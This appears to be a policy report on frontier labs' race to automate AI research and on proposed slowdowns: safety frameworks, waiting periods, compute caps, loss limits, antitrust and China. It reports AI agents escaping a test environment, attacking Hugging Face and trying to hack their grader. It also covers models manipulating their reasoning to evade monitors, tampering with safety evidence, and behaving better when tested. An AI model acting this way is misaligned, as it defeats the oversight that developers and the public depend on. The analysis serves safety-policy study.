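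Labs also use new models for research before outsiders can examine them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that an in-house model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. A lab working at twice the usual pace would make two months of ordinary progress in that time. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new model's first external release, although the company may also check earlier versions.

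A flaw in a research agent can spread to the models it helps to build. If an agent writes training tasks that reward code for looking correct, its successor may learn to hide mistakes. Anthropic also warns that AI systems inside a lab could deliberately manipulate how the lab trains their successors and the evidence it uses to judge whether they are safe, which a video generator has no opportunity to do.

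People may also lose track of how the research works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that labs could rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning to check its intentions. According to Kahn, GPT-6 Astra can manipulate that reasoning, and models now complete some complicated tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

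A lab with no rivals would face all of these problems too, but competition makes them worse because each extra week a lab spends on checking gives its rivals time to gain on it.

### What the safety frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for what they will do when a model becomes dangerously capable. All three frameworks treat AI research as a capability to watch, but their requirements differ.

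| Lab | Threshold | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress | Ambitious security projects, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability in AI self-improvement | At High, no release until it has reduced the risks enough; at Critical, safeguards during development as well |
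| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A "critical capability level" in machine-learning research | Stronger protection of the model, and an argued safety case before external release or high-risk internal use |

In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, so the pace has doubled if they improve 81-fold in a year, which would normally take two.

At the Critical level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. Google requires adequate security before it develops a model further, but a safety case only for release and for risky internal uses. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause if safety measures weren't ready in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will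 do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic says it weakened the promise because of competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet, so it made the change in anticipation. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Anthropic's argument may be correct, but this is still a clear case of competition weakening a safety commitment.

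The other two labs' rules also depend partly on rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. Google DeepMind may judge its security adequate if it matches other labs' security for similar models. A lab can lower its standards without breaking such a rule, and its rivals can then do the same.

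Labs mostly decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that OpenAI had outside evaluators test GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but not for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

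Anthropic has let outsiders check more of its reasoning. In February it argued that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support this claim. Such reviews matter more in a close race, because a lab that admits to reaching a threshold may have to take expensive precautions before its rivals do.

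### Was competition to blame in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's computing power.

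The incident raised the question of whether OpenAI had already passed its Critical threshold for hacking. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

Blaming competition would require evidence that OpenAI knew its containment was weak and put off fixing it to keep up with a rival, and Kahn reports none. Amodei says that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This could mean that competition makes every lab careless, or that nobody knows how to control such agents yet. OpenAI also paused some of its training afterwards, which a lab that cared only about speed wouldn't have done. It uses an extra 20% of compute for safety monitoring,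 according to TNW's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

OpenAI is working towards full recursive self-improvement, though it admits it doesn't know how to get there safely. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics, but gives this lower priority because it considers self-improvement and automated alignment research urgent. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* interprets that choice as a response to competitive pressure, but Pachocki's stated reason is the need for defences. OpenAI does say, in a statement quoted by gentic.news, that it expects self-improvement to increase competitive pressure among developers and countries.

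Two resignations that autumn suggest some staff had lost confidence in their employers. In September, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

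Coxon's criticism of two rivals is consistent with competition being the problem, but each company might also have underestimated the danger independently. A company's culture can also go wrong for many reasons besides competition. Insiders may know about risks that outsiders can't see, so their warnings deserve attention, but neither complaint, as reported, identifies a precaution that a lab dropped to keep up.

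### Using the agents for safety research

The most direct reply to these worries is OpenAI's argument that the same agents can speed up safety research. Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models partly supports this argument. OpenAI adds that more capable systems could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents.

Risk compensation limits this benefit if labs respond to every safety advance by going faster. Anthropic warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, people must consider that those systems may have manipulated the evidence. A lab would therefore need to check its safety research most carefully when its output is highest. OpenAI says it can't assume safety will keep pace with capabilities.

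### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can use competition to improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this "race to the top" as proving that a responsible practice is workable so that other companies copy it, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Amodei asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, Amodei says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

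The spread of safety frameworks gives this idea some support. Anthropic published its first one in September 2023, and by May 2024 Google DeepMind had become the third frontier company to adopt one. According to GovAI, laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks. Governments were also asking for safety plans, so Anthropic's example was probably only part of the reason the frameworks spread.

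Labs can more easily compete on practices that recruits and customers can see. A job candidate can compare published frameworks, but can't tell whether a lab cut a week from its internal tests. A rival can also adopt a new testing method without losing much time, but could lose the lead if it copied a long delay. The race to the top is therefore more likely to spread good methods than to slow the development of automated research. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

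### Can a clear lead buy time?

A lab that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes the argument that a responsible monopoly would be safer than breakneck competition, since society would have more time to understand and regulate AI. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader may pause once it has moved a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, even while the follower keeps racing, and wait until either safety research or the follower catches up.

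How the follower behaves depends partly on how badly it wants to stop the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a lagging state holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a larger gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. If labs believe that coding will decide the outcome of the whole competition, even a clear lead may not make the race less intense.

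Giving a careful lab a small advantage can also backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) considers a government that offers cheap compute to one developer. This often improves safety if that developer is much more careful than its rival, and a large enough subsidy can discourage the rival from taking risks to compete, but helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful can often be harmful.

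Anthropic has promised to delay development and release if it has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses its AI-research threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

That condition would be hard to meet in late 2026. OpenAI's models are about as capable as Anthropic's, and labs keep their newest models private, so Anthropic could rarely be sure that a competitor wasn't close. A three-month lead might also give a lab less than three months for careful work. If the follower's agents let it work at twice the ordinary pace, it would make up three months of ordinary progress in about six weeks. A lab would therefore need a much larger lead, and its rivals would have a strong incentive to speed up while it tried to build one.

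## Can rivals agree to go slower on automated AI research?

Rival labs can probably agree to short delays, and two of them took short delays on their own in 2026. A slowdown of a year or more would be much harder to arrange. Each lab would need to know how the others were using their compute, American competition law would have to allow the agreement, and Chinese labs would have time to catch up. If coding agents determine who wins the wider race, one would expect labs to resist slowing automated AI research more than any other kind, so the 2026 delays need an explanation.

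### What the labs did in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted an international effort because competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

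Between July and October, OpenAI restricted its own work three times, each time because of something its models had done or might be able to do:

- On 20 July, according to TNW, it took a training service offline and later restored it under tighter limits. For two weeks, it did no reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment.
- On 7 August, it moved its Astra model into more secure computing environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this was the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model over hacking concerns.
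- From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the capabilities of later models.

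### Where the freed compute went

OpenAI's August restriction shows how little a pause on one model may slow a lab down. TNW reported that in the week after 7 August, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in OpenAI's analysis. Roughly 15 of every 100 chips were no longer used for Astra, but 13 of those moved to other models, so total use fell by only about 2%.

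The other work may have been less valuable, since OpenAI had presumably judged Astra the better use of those chips. But researchers can test many training methods on a weaker model and apply them to the stronger one later. Pausing a single model therefore delays that model more than it delays the lab's research.

### Waiting periods

Amodei wants a law that extends Anthropic's experiment to every frontier lab. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen that period. The lab's researchers would keep using their older agents during the wait.

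A lab under a 90-day rule would be in much the same position as a rival that rents three-month-old agents. On the rough estimates used earlier for Anthropic, the lab's research would go about 1.4 times as fast as without agents, instead of 1.7 times.

The words "significantly more capable" leave room for evasion. A lab could give its researchers five small updates, none significant by itself, instead of one large one. It could also use the new model for safety research and then apply the findings to its other work. If the wait begins only when training ends, a lab might use a half-trained model. An auditor would need records of which model did each job inside the lab.

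A lab that waits alone but sells access to its new model in the meantime also risks a competitor using the model for research before the lab's own staff do.

### Caps on research compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit how much compute a lab spends on making its models more capable. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The lab logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, and with what code or model.
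2. People and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.
3. The lab publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An independent auditor checks them.

The table gives their example of a lab before and after a slowdown.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work reused for training | 66% | 20% |
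| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, the lab more than doubles the compute it uses to serve customers. That makes a cap easier to accept than a pause, since the lab can earn more while it slows down. The cap would also push the lab towards treating coding as an ordinary market.

In a shorter post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider capping the share of a lab's compute used for research at 15% from January 2027. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 for compute, reducing that share from 66% to 15% would roughly halve the speed of research. The actual slowdown would be greater because the lab's research agents also run on the capped compute. But a lab that doubled its total compute could also double its research compute under the cap.

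Dean and Larsen admit that basic auditing would not be enough. They worry most about labs that use outside compute or label capabilities research as something else. To help catch mislabelling, each disclosure would describe about 30 projects not labelled as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute for those projects actually went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

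With stronger measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the lab's total compute, a lab that reports 15% could be using 21%. That would make its research about 16% faster than an honest rival's, a tempting advantage but much smaller than it would gain by ignoring the cap.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI (2026) argues that labs should compare their models' pretraining loss, or perplexity, and use it to set shared safety standards. Labs would commit not to train past a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit.

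Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Crossing that range would have taken OpenAI about 11 months at the old rate but would take about seven weeks at the new one, so labs would have little time to negotiate a limit once they got close.

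Labs would first have to make their loss figures comparable. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their losses per token are 0.91 and 0.70, so under a limit of 0.70, only the second lab would have to stop. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would solve this.

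Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises three harder objections, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) summarises.

First, loss doesn't capture what models learn in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic scores their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

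Second, a lab could change its training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to words containing that letter. An auditor would notice this trick, but might not notice a subtler one.

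Third, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic also warns that labs could use the time to find better training methods.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure the first problem. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If this holds for the leading labs, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Labs that couldn't improve pretraining would probably work harder on everything else, so the slowdown could be smaller.

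These objections apply to using loss alone, which Pachocki didn't propose. Kaplan would also track how capable a finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think even a simple loss limit would help if a reasonable outside body judged compliance.

### Permission that depends on safety evidence

Another of Amodei's proposals would let a government block a lab from training, using or releasing a frontier model that posed an unacceptable risk. The lab would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one in-house. The government or licensed outside organisations would test the model, and independent evaluators inside the lab would have roughly the same access as employees.

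This approach targets danger directly, so a lab with good safety methods could keep going. But someone has to decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government this power but expects disputes, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. A lab could also choose favourable tests, and a model might behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Larsen and colleagues therefore consider a loss limit harder to game than a requirement for a convincing safety argument.

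### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of Amodei's measures. Larsen and Dean made a rough estimate for a compute cap.

| Measure | Main assumption | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
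| Wait of 14 days | Continues throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities in general | Not given |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | Starts in January 2027 | About a year, to an intelligence explosion | Not given |

Lifland stresses that the delays from waiting periods are very uncertain. It is also generous to assume that every small improvement would be subject to a wait, since Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models.

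The pretraining delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's researchers keep working during it. When the run starts, they can use six more weeks of discoveries, so the model arrives later but is better than it would have been. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

Olle Häggström, a critic of Amodei's plan, assumes the 14-day wait has a larger effect but still considers it hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes six more generations of Claude before AI escapes human control and no progress during each wait, which gives a total delay of 84 days. But researchers can keep working with the previous model. If it is two months older, the earlier estimates suggest that their research would go 1.5 times as fast as without agents, instead of 1.7 times. Each wait would then set research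 back by about three days of progress at the pace without agents, and six waits by about 17 days, which is close to Lifland's figure.

Labs may also make up some of the lost time later. Under a loss limit, they could keep finding better training methods and use them all at once when the limit ended. Someone could also leak or steal those methods before then. Larsen and colleagues note that a compute cap has a similar problem, because a lab could move its chips back to capabilities research. They still think the delay is worth having unless the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

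### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

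A lab can usually avoid the legal problem by acting alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could adopt individually, which is probably safer legally than a joint promise. But the main attraction of an agreement is that each lab can make its restraint depend on a promise from its rivals, and a lab acting alone can't do that.

A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would solve this. The government could also explain what labs may discuss. Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance. A compute cap may be easier to defend than a delayed release, because customers could get more service from existing models while they waited for better ones.

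### Followers in China

Chinese labs could use an American slowdown to catch up. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail by about three to seven months, so a two-month delay would leave most American labs ahead, but a year's delay would not if Chinese labs kept up their pace.

Chinese labs might not keep up their pace if American labs slowed down, because some of them apparently learn a lot from American models. If American labs released fewer new models, Chinese labs would have less to copy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

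Lifland doubts that any slowdown short enough to preserve the American lead would make AI safe. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, so China would probably have to slow down too. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal. If that failed, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he wants cooperation with China on safety.

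### Doubts about the need to slow down

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress question whether "pacing" is defined precisely enough yet to become policy. Slowing AI could delay new medicines and other benefits, and scarce compute or harder problems might keep progress at its current rate even as agents do more of the research. METR later found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, which makes a steady rate less likely but doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

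Fist and Khan still want the government to prepare by identifying which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, then encouraging labs to move people and compute from those to safety work and useful applications. They worry that politicians would otherwise respond to a crisis with a crude measure such as a ban on data centres.

A limit that applies only above a high threshold is a sensible way to handle disagreement about how much coding agents will speed up AI research. People who expect a small effect can accept the limit because they don't expect labs to reach the threshold. But if progress speeds up as abruptly as some forecasters expect, labs could pass the threshold before the government has learned to measure it.

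### What voluntary restraint reveals

Labs might slow down because the advantage from coding agents is smaller than they claim, because they think the danger is larger, or because slowing down would require them to give up little. An invented example can separate these explanations. Two equal labs compete for a prize of 100, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. The chance of disaster is 20% if both race, 12% if only one does and 5% if both wait. The table gives Lab 1's expected payoff.

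| Lab 1's choice | Lab 2's choice | Racing alone gives an 80% chance of winning | Racing alone gives a 52% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Race | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | Race | 17.6 | 42.2 |
| Race | Wait | 70.4 | 45.8 |
| Wait | Wait | 47.5 | 47.5 |

If a lab would lose most of its chance of winning by waiting, it should race whatever its rival does, even though both labs would be better off if they both waited. But it should wait, even if its rival races, when waiting would only slightly reduce its chance of winning. So a lab may be willing to slow down a little on its own but not a lot, even if its view of the value of winning and the danger of racing stays the same.

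Anthropic's behaviour fits this pattern. A 14-day wait probably sets it back by about three days of progress per model. It recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days but hasn't adopted such a wait by itself. If its leaders thought newer coding agents gave them little advantage, they would expect to lose little by adopting the longer wait, so their reluctance suggests that they take the advantage seriously.

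The six-week pretraining delay seems a more serious sacrifice. It may barely affect when dangerous AI arrives, but it could let OpenAI or Google release a better model first and win customers. Anthropic may have judged that a stolen or misaligned model would hurt it more than the delay. OpenAI's pauses also suggest a greater fear of accidents, since each followed a specific warning, though the company kept using most of its chips in August.

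A lab would give much stronger evidence by keeping to an expensive limit after a competitor had overtaken it. Anthropic says it will postpone pretraining further if necessary, and by January it may have to decide whether to do so while a rival is already selling a newer model.
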